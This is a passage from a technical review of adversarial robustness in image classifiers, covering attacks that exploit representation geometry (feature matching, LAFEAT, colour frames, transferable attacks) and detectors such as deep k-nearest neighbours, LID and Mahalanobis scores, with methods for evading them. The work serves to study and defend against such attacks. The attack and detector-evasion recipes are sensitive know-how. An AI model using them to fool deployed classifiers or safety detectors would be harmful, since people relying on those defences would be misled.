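Geometric terms have held up best when added to adversarial training rather than used in place of it. On Croce and Hein's list, the method of Mao and colleagues has 47.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for ordinary adversarial training of the same architecture. The two networks may differ in other details of training, and TRADES does better than both with that architecture. The superclass penalty of Bai and colleagues also improved accuracy slightly under AutoAttack. *Nearest Neighbor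 Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025) follows the same approach. For each attacked image, it finds the nearest representations from other classes and removes the part of the image's representation that points towards them.

Mao and colleagues reward compact classes, while Bai and colleagues reward similar scores within a superclass. These aims partly conflict, yet both seem to help a little. The gains may therefore come from regularisation in general (any extra constraint that limits overfitting) rather than from one particular geometry. A useful control would be to apply Bai and colleagues' penalty with the ten classes split at random into groups of six and four. If the random groups improved robustness as much as the animal and vehicle groups, the improvement would not depend on the semantic content of the grouping.

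## How can representation geometry be used to generate adversarial inputs?

An attacker can alter an image to move its internal representation toward a chosen point, instead of optimizing directly for a wrong label. This is easy on standard networks, where an almost invisible change can give a photograph nearly the same representation as an unrelated one. Robust networks resist this much better. Attackers can still gain from using their hidden layers, but on well-defended networks the gain is small compared with what strong ordinary attacks already achieve.

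### Matching another image's representation

A feature-matching attack starts from a source image $x_s$ and a target image $x_t$ and looks for

$$x' = \arg\min_{x} \|R_l(x) - R_l(x_t)\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x - x_s\|_\infty \le \delta ,$$

where $R_l(x)$ lists the activations of layer $l$. Representation inversion uses nearly the same objective, but with no effective limit on the change. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) introduced the attack in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They mostly used a budget of 10 brightness levels out of 255 and Caffenet, an early ImageNet network with 4,096 activations in its penultimate layer.

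Although the objective doesn't use labels, optimizing it changed the labels the networks predicted. For 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, Caffenet never assigned the altered image the source's label, and it assigned the target's label in 95% of cases. Several other networks assigned the target's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

The altered images matched their targets in representation as well as in label. At a budget of 5 levels, the average distance to the target's representation fell to 32% of its original value, and at 10 levels it fell to 12%. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the target had the same three nearest neighbours. Only 8% of the altered images were closer to their source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other. Sabour and colleagues also found that the new representations were typical of natural images near the target, unlike those of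 ordinary adversarial examples.

Sabour and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks over short distances. To test this, Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image and repeated the search. The resulting images never got closer to the target than about 80% of the original distance, so linearity probably doesn't explain this attack. In the other experiment, they attacked Caffenet with random, untrained weights. When the weight vectors were orthogonal, the attack got within about two percentage points of the closeness to the target it achieved in the trained network's penultimate layer. The weakness may therefore come from the architecture, in which case standard training fails to remove it.

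The attack was less reliable on small images. It worked for some MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, but for others Sabour and colleagues had to raise the limit on pixel changes until traces of the target became visible. Part of the reason may be that a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values to change, compared with 154,587 for Caffenet's input.

### Why a robust network usually requires a visible change

Sabour and colleagues did not test their feature-matching attack on adversarially trained networks, but part of the result follows from how a classifier works. The readout computes the label from the representation alone, so images with the same representation get the same label. If a network labels every image within $\varepsilon$ of a cat photograph "cat", an attack limited to those images cannot exactly match the representation of a photograph that the network labels "truck".

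This argument does not apply to images whose labels an attacker can still change, which are about half of all images for many robust CIFAR-10 networks. It also does not rule out giving an image of one cat the representation of a different cat, and it covers only changes up to $\varepsilon$. For larger changes, the evidence is a constrained search by Engstrom and colleagues, in which a robust network's representation approached the target's only when the change was far larger than the training budget.

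Lower sensitivity helps to explain this. Let $L$ again be the furthest that an input change of length 1 can move the representation. Moving the representation a distance $D$ then takes an input change of length at least $D/L$, and this minimum rises as $L$ falls.

Whether a change is visible depends on its direction as well as its length. A change of length 20 spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph alters each pixel value by only about 13 levels, which could pass for faint noise. But adversarial training makes a network insensitive to most faint noise, so the search has to use patterns that still move the representation, and in robust networks these tend to look like parts of objects. That would explain why features of the target appeared in Engstrom and colleagues' images even at small radii.

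### Using hidden layers to fool the output

An attack can also target an earlier layer. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that networks trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues resist changes to the input, but their hidden layers are still highly vulnerable to perturbations. An attack based on this finding was about as strong as PGD.

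Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) developed a stronger version in *LAFEAT*. Their attacker knows the network completely and proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze the network and train a small linear classifier on the output of each hidden block, using clean images.
2. Choose the block whose classifier helps the attack most, usually the second to last.
3. Change the input by gradient steps that raise the loss of a mixture of the two sets of class scores.
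4. Show the resulting image to the original network and record its label.

The mixture in step 3 is

$$z = \beta\,\frac{h(x)}{\sigma_h} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{s(x)}{\sigma_s},$$

where $h(x)$ are the hidden classifier's scores and $s(x)$ the network's own. Each $\sigma$ is the lead of the true class over the best wrong one. Dividing by it stops the gradient from vanishing when the classifier is very confident. The attacker tries several values of $\beta$ and ignores the hidden classifier once it is wrong.

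Yu and colleagues noticed that some defences with excellent results against PGD failed when PGD targeted a hidden block. The loss can therefore be flat at the output even when hidden activations are easy to disturb. The table gives the accuracy of some published CIFAR-10 defences under a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Adversarial weight perturbation, in the first row, is a variant of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights.

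| Defence | Reported | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.04% | 63.26% | 60.04% | 59.94% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.50% | 53.08% | 52.94% |
| Neural level sets | 79.67% | 79.83% | 40.22% | 39.77% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.70% | 73.13% | 36.45% | 35.14% |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68% | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.09% |
| Manifold regularization | 77.68% | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.21% |

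AutoAttack, which doesn't use hidden layers, had already found nearly all of the large drops from the reported figures. LAFEAT lowered accuracy by a further 0.1 to 2.3 points across all 20 CIFAR-10 defences, and by at most 0.22 points for the 12 most robust. For well-trained robust networks, using hidden layers therefore exposed few weaknesses that a good attack on the output would miss.

Using hidden features reduced the computation the attack needed. A version of LAFEAT that needs at most 6,000 passes through the network per image beat AutoAttack, which needs up to 8,300, on every defence. Hidden features also contributed more than any of the attack's other three refinements.

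Yu and colleagues then trained two networks with ordinary adversarial training, adding robust classifiers to the hidden blocks of one of them. The network with the added classifiers had 41.26% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 41.05% for the other. This gain is too small to conclude much from a single pair of networks.

### Wrong labels without leaving the cluster

Jin, Zhang and colleagues asked what such attacks do to the class clusters inside a robust network. In *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective* (2023), they measured nearest-class-mean accuracy on test images at every layer $l$, with class means $\mu^l_k$ from the training images. The printed rule for choosing the label is

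$$\arg\max_{k}\, \|R_l(x) - \mu^l_k\|_p ,$$

which picks the farthest mean. This must be a slip for $\arg\min$, because the farthest mean would almost never belong to the right class in a network that separates its classes well.

Jin and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and MART. On clean test images, nearest-class-mean accuracy rose with depth until it roughly matched the network's accuracy, which was 81.0% after 160 epochs of ordinary adversarial training. They call this the clustering effect. It doesn't imply that the clusters are tight or that the classes form a hierarchy.

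They then compared 100 steps of PGD, which attacks the output, with 100 steps of LAFEAT. The network's accuracy and its nearest-class-mean accuracy still met in the deep layers under PGD, but not under LAFEAT. The network's accuracy was lower under LAFEAT than under PGD (37.05% compared with 38.75% for ordinary adversarial training), but its nearest-class-mean accuracy was higher. LAFEAT also moved the representations in the last convolutional layer less on average. Some attacked images evidently stayed nearest to their own class mean even though the network misclassified them.

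Suppose the cat mean is at 1 and the dog mean is at −1 on some axis, but the network switches from "cat" to "dog" at 0.4 instead of at the midpoint, 0. An attack that moves a cat image's representation from 1 to 0.3 changes the network's label, although the representation is still closer to the cat mean. A stronger attack that moves it to −0.5 would also change the label given by the nearest mean.

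Jin and colleagues found that PGD, which follows the gradient of the output loss, shifts the representation at every layer roughly along that layer's gradient. They conclude that adversarial training on PGD images covers only a narrow range of shifts and leaves the network untrained on others.

The comparison may be flawed. Yu and colleagues' implementation of LAFEAT stops as soon as the label changes, while PGD normally runs through all its steps. If Jin and colleagues ran both in their usual form, the LAFEAT images would lie just across the decision boundary and the PGD images well beyond it. That alone could explain LAFEAT's smaller shifts and higher nearest-class-mean accuracy, but not its higher success rate. Stopping PGD at the first wrong label would show how much of the difference remains.

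### Pulling features towards their class means

To close the gap, Jin and colleagues changed both halves of adversarial training and called the result sufficient adversarial training (SAT). The attack inside the training loop now looks for a change $\delta$ that raises the loss without moving the hidden representations far:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \frac{\Lambda}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\|R_l(x+\delta) - R_l(x)\|_2 .$$

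The procedure draws $\Lambda$ at random from a range that starts at 0, so some training images resemble PGD's and others resemble LAFEAT's. The weight update also penalizes the spread of each class around its mean in the layers of the last block, which pulls attacked images towards their class means.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, first without SAT and then with it. AWP stands for adversarial weight perturbation. The last column compares each network's lower score under the two attacks, since an attacker can choose whichever works better.

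| Network and base method | Clean | AutoAttack | LAFEAT | Gain in lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 81.32 → 81.77% | 38.02 → 42.52% | 37.05 → 43.08% | 5.5 points |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 82.45 → 82.25% | 43.38 → 43.69% | 42.02 → 45.35% | 1.7 points |
| ResNet-18, AWP | 82.97 → 82.68% | 47.36 → 47.64% | 46.14 → 48.95% | 1.5 points |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary | 83.52 → 84.22% | 44.24 → 44.10% | 41.71 → 43.75% | 2.0 points |
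| WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 84.25 → 84.90% | 47.57 → 48.28% | 45.31 → 49.35% | 3.0 points |
| WideResNet-28-10, AWP | 84.16 → 84.50% | 50.14 → 51.44% | 48.61 → 54.70% | 2.8 points |

SAT helped most against LAFEAT, the attack it was designed for. Against AutoAttack, five of the six results improved by at most 1.3 points, and one of those five got slightly worse. After SAT, nearest-class-mean accuracy in the last layers also came closer to the network's own accuracy under both attacks. The gains persisted when Jin and colleagues ran the attacks for 1,000 steps.

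The baselines are weak because Jin and colleagues trained without data augmentation. Their ordinary ResNet-18 has 38.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Bai and colleagues' ResNet-18 had 41.9% even at its last checkpoint. The AutoAttack figures also look too high. LAFEAT lowers accuracy by 1.2 to 2.3 points more than AutoAttack on the TRADES and AWP baselines, but Yu and colleagues found a difference of 0.14 points or less for the same two methods. The ResNet-18 with AWP even has higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD (47.07%), although AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD.

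Adding a million synthetic images to the training data nearly removed SAT's advantage under AutoAttack, with TRADES reaching 63.46% accuracy and TRADES with SAT reaching 63.56%. Under LAFEAT, the gap was larger (62.88% versus 64.17%). The main results don't separate the effect of the changed attack from that of the clustering penalty, so either could be responsible for the gains.

A related method constrains relations between images instead of distances to a mean. *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that, in an adversarially trained network, the matrix of similarities between clean images is more compact than the one for attacked images. The method penalizes differences between the two matrices.

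### Fragile directions in a robust representation

The readout also affects how robust a representation looks. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) tested this in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* by freezing adversarially trained networks up to the penultimate layer and training a new linear readout on clean images for 15 epochs. An earlier study of a single model had found that this left robustness intact. The table gives accuracy before and after replacing the readout, under 20 steps of PGD with the same ℓ2 budget as in training.

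| Network and training budget | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 0.5 | 88.34 → 88.78% | 68.30 → 67.16% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 2 | 64.43 → 72.23% | 33.38 → 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 4 | 46.54 → 56.48% | 16.26 → 4.87% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 3 | 62.83 → 64.06% | 38.94 → 34.53% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 5 | 56.13 → 58.70% | 27.78 → 22.10% |

This fits Terzi and colleagues' finding that robust representations keep information the classifier hardly uses. The new readout uses that information, which an attacker can easily change. Carletti and colleagues conclude that the latent space of robust networks is "not inherently robust". This conclusion matters mainly for networks trained with large budgets, because the loss is only about one point at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. It also matters to anyone who attaches a new readout to a robust network and expects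 the result to be equally robust.

This may explain why LAFEAT gains so little on well-trained networks. Its hidden-layer classifiers are trained on clean images, so they probably rely partly on fragile information too. Disturbing that information fools these classifiers, but it affects the final label only if later layers use the same information.

The same study suggests another way to exploit robust representations. Robust networks rely more on colour than standard ones do. When Carletti and colleagues replaced every pixel of each CIFAR-10 picture with that picture's average colour, a standard ResNet-18 labelled 8.0% of the pictures correctly, and robust ones labelled 15.6% to 17.6% correctly. An attacker can use this reliance by adding a coloured frame. A frame 5 pixels wide covers less than 9% of an ImageNet picture and leaves the object clearly visible, but it reduced the accuracy of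 robust networks by more than twice as much as that of standard ones. The attack requires no gradient, and the change it makes is too large for any small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget.

### Attacks that transfer to other networks

An attacker who can't inspect a network can make adversarial examples on a different one and hope they transfer. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified on average 54% of their feature-matching images, but usually didn't give them the target image's label. Making an unknown network misclassify an image is much easier than making it assign a particular label.

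*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) proposes making targeted attacks on a slightly robust source network so that the altered images transfer better to other networks. This fits the metamer results of Feather and colleagues, which suggest that robust networks have fewer quirks of their own. An attack on such a network has to use features that other networks are more likely to share.

Making the source network only slightly robust should help the attacker most, because changing a more robust network's representation takes a larger alteration, which eventually exceeds the attacker's perturbation budget. The best source network would then no longer depend on features peculiar to it but would still respond to small changes. This is an inference from the geometry, and the best level of robustness probably depends on the budget.

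Attackers can also aim at a class instead of a single image. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, describes methods that help attacks transfer to other models by aligning an image's features with those of the target class. It also covers methods that use the geometry of an image generator, rather than that of the classifier under attack, by altering the generator's compressed code and decoding the result into an image.

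### Which wrong labels can an attacker reach?

For an image with true label $y$, the distance in representation space to the boundary with class $c$ is

$$d_c = \frac{s_y - s_c}{\|w_y - w_c\|_2},$$

where $s$ are the class scores and $w$ the readout weights. Jin and colleagues use essentially this ratio in a guarantee of robustness. If an attack can move the representation by at most $L\varepsilon$, it can produce the label $c$ only if $d_c \le L\varepsilon$.

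The distances from an image to the class boundaries differ between the paired and equidistant layouts, although the class means are all 3.16 from the centre in both. Suppose an image of a cat lies exactly at its class mean and the boundaries run midway between the means. In the paired layout, the dog boundary is 1 away, the car boundary 3 and the truck boundary 3.16. In the equidistant layout, all three are 2.58 away.

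| Largest shift an attack can cause | Wrong labels within reach, paired | Wrong labels within reach, equidistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | none |
| 1.5 | dog | none |
| 2.8 | dog | dog, car, truck |
| 3.5 | dog, car, truck | dog, car, truck |

A hierarchy makes it easier for an attacker to cause a first mistake but harder to cause a severe one. Equal spacing makes the first mistake harder to cause, but an attacker who can cause one kind of mistake can cause every kind.

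For standard networks, the layout of classes in representation space hardly matters, because attacks can move representations far enough to reach any label. Sabour and colleagues chose their targets at random and nearly always got the target's label, and the targeted attack of Su and colleagues succeeded on every image. The layout should matter in robust networks, where the possible shifts are closer in size to the distances between classes. These networks tend to confuse related classes under attack, as expected from a layout that pairs related classes.

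Distances alone can't give a reliable ranking, since a network may be more sensitive in some directions than in others. Su and colleagues found that untargeted attacks on standard networks with nearly equidistant class means still produced some wrong labels far more often than others. For small ℓ∞ changes, a better estimate of the budget needed to reach class $c$ is

$$\varepsilon_c \approx \frac{s_y - s_c}{\|\nabla_x (s_y - s_c)\|_1},$$

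where the denominator adds up the sizes of the gradient's entries over all pixel values. Suppose the true class leads "dog" by 3 points and "truck" by 6, and the denominators are 150 and 100. The estimated budgets are 0.02 and 0.06, or about 5/255 and 15/255, so an attacker with the usual 8/255 should be able to reach "dog" but not "truck". If the denominator for "truck" were 400, "truck" would need only about 4/255 and would be easier to reach than "dog", even though its score is further behind. Comparing these estimates with the success of targeted attacks on a robust network would show how much depends on the distances between classes and how much on uneven sensitivity.

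## How can representation geometry be used to detect adversarial inputs?

When an attack makes a network label a picture of a cat "dog", the picture's representation may still be unusual for a dog. It may have cats as neighbours in an early layer, or lie in the sparse region just past the class boundary. A detector rejects images whose representations are unusual in such ways. Three detectors from 2018 did well in their original tests, but few of the attacks in those tests were designed to evade them, and detectors have generally failed once attackers took them into account. Adversarial training might make evasion harder, though the direct evidence for this is limited.

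All three detectors work with a trained network. They compare a new image's activations with those of clean training images, turn the comparison into a score, and reject the image if the score is too unusual.

### Counting neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, check whether the training images support a network's answer. Their procedure has five steps:

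1. At every layer, find the $k$ training images whose activations are most similar to those of the new image $x$, and note their labels.
2. For each possible label $j$, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label. This count is $\alpha(x, j)$.
3. Compute the same count for a set of clean calibration images, using their true labels.
4. Let $p_j(x)$ be the share of calibration images whose count is at least as high as $\alpha(x, j)$.
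5. Give $x$ the label with the highest $p_j(x)$, and report that value as the answer's credibility.

For example, with three layers and $k = 75$, an image has 225 neighbours in total. An attacked cat might have 55 cats and 10 dogs among its neighbours in the first layer, 40 cats and 30 dogs in the second, and 5 cats and 70 dogs in the third. Across the layers, 115 neighbours have a label other than "dog" and 125 have a label other than "cat", so the answer is "dog", the label with the lower count. But if only 15 of 750 calibration images have a count of 115 or more, the credibility of that answer is 0.02.

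Papernot and McDaniel tested small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and a set of traffic signs. The method hardly changed accuracy on clean images. Under attack, it often recovered the right label because the input's neighbours in early layers still had that label. The table covers three attacks, including BIM, which is essentially PGD without the random start, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

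| Dataset and attack | Accuracy, network alone | Accuracy with neighbour counts |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST, BIM | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN, FGSM | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN, BIM | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN, Carlini–Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |

The method worked best against the attack that makes the smallest changes, which probably disturbs the early layers least. BIM keeps altering an image after the predicted label has changed, and most of its images were still mislabeled.

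Many of the wrong answers had low credibility, so a threshold could have rejected them. On the traffic signs, most attacked images had credibility below 0.5. But credibility is a rank among clean images, so a threshold of 0.5 could also reject up to about half of all clean images. To keep that share near 5%, the threshold would have to be about 0.05.

### Estimating the local dimension

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measure how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it multiplies the number by 4, and in $m$ dimensions by $2^m$. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is an estimate of $m$ around a single point. With $r_i$ as the distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbour, the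 estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}.$$

If a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, its estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is 1.7, but if they are at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the estimate is 12.5. The second estimate is higher because the neighbours are all at similar distances, with none close to the point.

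Ma and colleagues expect attacked images to resemble the second case. They assume that normal images lie on surfaces with few dimensions. An attack can change every pixel, so it will probably push the image slightly off its surface, to a place where the nearest images belong to several surfaces.

The detector computes one estimate per layer from the input's distances to a random batch of 100 normal images. A logistic regression then uses these estimates to tell attacked images from normal ones. Its training data also include images with random noise of the same size as the attack, labeled as normal, because otherwise it might learn to reject any noisy photograph.

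The usual measure of success is AUC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a random unattacked one, which is 50% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC was 98.9% for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 82.4% for a one-step gradient attack. Trained only on images from the one-step attack, it still reached 93.3% on the Carlini–Wagner attack. The estimates for attacked images differed noticeably from those for unattacked images only in the last, fully connected layers. By contrast, much of the information in Papernot and McDaniel's neighbour counts comes from early layers.

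### Measuring the distance to class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an image lies from the nearest class mean. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large if clean images rarely deviate that far in the same direction. The score is

$$M(x) = \max_c\; -\,(R(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (R(x)-\mu_c),$$

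where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance, averaged over all classes. The highest possible score is 0, for an image exactly at a class mean.

The paired layout, with its cat mean at (3, 1) and dog mean at (3, −1), is enough to work out a score by hand. Let the images of each class scatter around their mean with a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.04 along the second, independently. Then $\Sigma^{-1}$ multiplies squared deviations by 1 and by 25. An attack moves a cat to (3, −0.4), just past the midpoint between cats and dogs, so the network labels it "dog". Its squared distances to the two means are

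$$\text{dog: } 1\cdot 0^2 + 25\cdot 0.6^2 = 9, \qquad \text{cat: } 1\cdot 0^2 + 25\cdot 1.4^2 = 49.$$

The car and truck means are farther away than the dog mean, so the score is −9. If the scatter is normally distributed, only 1.1% of real dogs score that low, and a threshold of −5.99, which rejects 5% of clean images, detects the attack.

Euclidean distance would not reveal the attack, because the attacked cat is only 0.6 from the dog mean, while a clean dog at (4.5, −1.1) is 1.5 away. The clean dog's score of −2.5 is still well within the normal range because dogs often vary that much along the first axis.

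An attack that goes a little further escapes. At (3, −0.7) the cat would score −2.25, better than about a third of real dogs.

The full method also alters the image slightly in the direction that raises its score, which tends to widen the gap between normal and abnormal images. It then computes a score at several layers and combines these scores with weights from a logistic regression. Lee and colleagues compared the full method with LID on CIFAR-10, using a 34-layer ResNet. All figures are AUC.

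| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | LID, trained on FGSM only | Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| BIM | 96.3% | 99.6% | 95.4% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool | 88.5% | 91.6% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 82.2% | 95.8% | 77.5% | 93.9% |

DeepFool, like the Carlini–Wagner attack, searches for a small change that just crosses a decision boundary. LID's scores also show how much such results depend on the setting. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues measured 98.9% with their network, while Lee and colleagues measured 82.2% with theirs.

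The Mahalanobis score can miss adversarial images because it ignores the network's predicted label. If a network labels an image "dog" but the image's representation is exactly at the cat mean, the image gets a perfect score. Jin and colleagues found that some attacked images stay nearest to the mean of their true class even though the network mislabels them. Measuring the distance to the mean of the predicted class would catch more of these images.

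The score is still in use. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), for example, applies it to prompts that attack language models.

### What happens when the attacker knows about the detector?

An attacker who knows about a detector can search for an image that the network misclassifies and the detector accepts. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tried this on ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six also did significantly worse than believed against a strong attack that wasn't designed to evade them.

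One of the ten was a second network whose output $D(x)$ is positive when it takes an image to be attacked. On MNIST it caught 98% of attacks that ignored it. Carlini and Wagner then treated "attacked" as an eleventh class and gave it the score

$$s_{11}(x) = \big(D(x) + 1\big)\cdot \max_{j \le 10} s_j(x).$$

When $D(x)$ and the highest of the other scores are both positive, this score is higher than all the others. So if a wrong digit has the highest of the eleven scores, the image has fooled both the network and the detector. An ordinary attack on this combined classifier succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than before.

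Unlike that detector, another one in the study measured geometry, scoring each image by the density of clean representations around it. Ma and colleagues report that detection became substantially harder once Carlini and Wagner included this density in the attack's objective.

The 2017 study tested none of the three detectors described above, because they came later. Their designers tested them against adaptive attacks to different degrees. Lee and colleagues used only fixed attacks in their main experiments.

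Papernot and McDaniel applied the feature-matching attack of Sabour and colleagues to the first layer. Each image's target was an image of another class that was already close to it in that layer. The attack changed the method's answer for 19.6% of MNIST images at a budget of 0.3 (about 77 brightness levels) and for 70.0% of SVHN images at a budget of 0.1 (about 26 levels). These budgets are large, and Papernot and McDaniel note that many of the altered digits had become ambiguous to people too. But the attack tried only one target per image and one layer, so a more thorough one would probably succeed more often.

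Ma and colleagues added the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimate to the objective of the Carlini–Wagner attack. When the detector used all layers, the attack failed on every image, and when the detector used only one, it failed on at least 95.7% of images. They conclude that including LID in the attack does not make detection harder, but it seems more likely that the attack was weak. It had no limit on the size of the change, so it could in principle have turned each image into an ordinary picture of another class, which the detector would usually accept. Its complete failure suggests that the search got stuck. The attack also lowered the estimate at only one layer, even when the detector used all of them. Carlini and Wagner had warned that attacking with the most obvious objective often makes a defence look much stronger than it is.

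An attacker may not need to know about detection based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to evade it. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found LID ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the adversarial examples came from a different network.

### A robust detector would imply a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) reports that later evaluations completely broke many published detectors. It also proves that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier for input changes half as large as those the detector handles, which gives a theoretical reason to expect these failures.

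A detector here means a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust on a clean image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within distance $\varepsilon$, either rejects it or labels it correctly. To build the classifier, take an image $\hat x$ that an attacker has moved by at most $\varepsilon/2$ from $x$:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, use that label.
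2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always finds an image, because the clean image $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts $x$. Any image the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from $x$. The detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the image's label must be correct.

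Step 2 is impractical when the detector is a deep network, because no practical method can search every image within a given distance of $\hat x$. The theorem therefore does not provide a usable classifier. It would also matter less if slow classifiers could be far more robust than fast ones. Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to use more computation to gain robustness, and that the main bottleneck seems to be training data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked training images, so more computation would not obviously help.

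If that is right, claims about detectors can be checked against what robust classifiers achieve. Tramèr checked 14 detectors this way, subtracting the reported rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors from 100%. In 12 cases, the result implied a classifier far better than any that existed at the time. Lee and colleagues' figures imply at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 10/255, where the best comparable classifier had 59%. Ma and colleagues' figures imply at least 99% on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 2.1, compared with 72% for the best comparable classifier.

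The classifiers in this comparison date from 2021 or earlier, but the claim doesn't hold for newer ones on CIFAR-10 either. The most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison has 75.3% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and its accuracy at 10/255 can't be higher. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that competitive models on RobustBench still rely on adversarial training.

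The comparison is somewhat unfair to the detectors' designers because it treats their results against fixed attacks as claims about all attacks. Ma and colleagues, for example, presented LID mainly as a way to describe adversarial examples and called their detection results preliminary. The comparison is still appropriate for anyone who wants to rely on those results for security.

The theorem closely matches results for defences with mathematical guarantees. On CIFAR-10, one classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255, and a separately developed detector has 37% at 8/255. When both budgets are doubled, the classifier has 33% at 8/255 and the detector has 32% at 16/255. Detection seems easier than classification, but only to the extent that a detector can tolerate changes about twice as large at similar accuracy.

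### Most alarms would be false

Even a detector that nobody tries to evade can be of little use if attacks are rare. Take one that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly rejects 5% of clean images, and let one input in a thousand be an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 1.9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

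AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common attacks are. It also averages over all thresholds, although only those with very few false alarms would be practical. Experiments also usually contain many attacked images. If half the images were attacked, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each altered image independently has a 5% chance of passing the detector, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will pass. But the failed attempts would trigger many alarms, so a detector may be better at revealing a series of attempts from one source than at judging a single image.

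### Does adversarial training make detection easier?

Adversarial training reduces how far an attack shifts an image's representation, so fewer attacks succeed. Ismalej and colleagues suggest using this shift to identify attacked inputs. But measuring it requires the clean version of the image, which a defender doesn't have, so a detector can only compare the image with other images.

By that comparison, the attacks that still succeed may be harder to detect in a robust network, where clean test images are farther from collapse than in a standard network and images of different classes mix more. If the variance along the second axis in the Mahalanobis example were 0.25 instead of 0.04, with everything else unchanged, the attacked cat at (3, −0.4) would score −1.44, higher than about half of real dogs. The midpoint between the cat and dog means would score −4, still above the threshold of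 −5.99. An attack could therefore move a cat's representation straight from the cat mean to the dog mean without its score ever falling below the threshold.

However, evading a detector should take a larger change to the input when the network is robust. The attacker needs both a wrong label and a representation that looks normal for that label. Feature-matching attacks achieve this in standard networks with almost invisible changes, but they required much larger ones in the robust network of Engstrom and colleagues. A detector might therefore help against attacks designed to evade it, even if it adds little against other attacks.

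There is too little direct evidence to say which effect is larger. The original experiments with all three detectors used standard networks, and Ismalej and colleagues did not test a detector. A useful experiment would run the same detectors on standard and robust networks under adaptive attack and count the test images that an attacker can alter so that the network mislabels them and the detector accepts them. Detection rates alone would mislead because they leave out how often attacks succeed. If every attack succeeds on a standard network, a detector that catches 95% of successful attacks lets 5% through. If attacks succeed on half of the images on a robust network, a detector that catches 80% of them lets 10% through, but it may remain far more effective once the attacker adapts.

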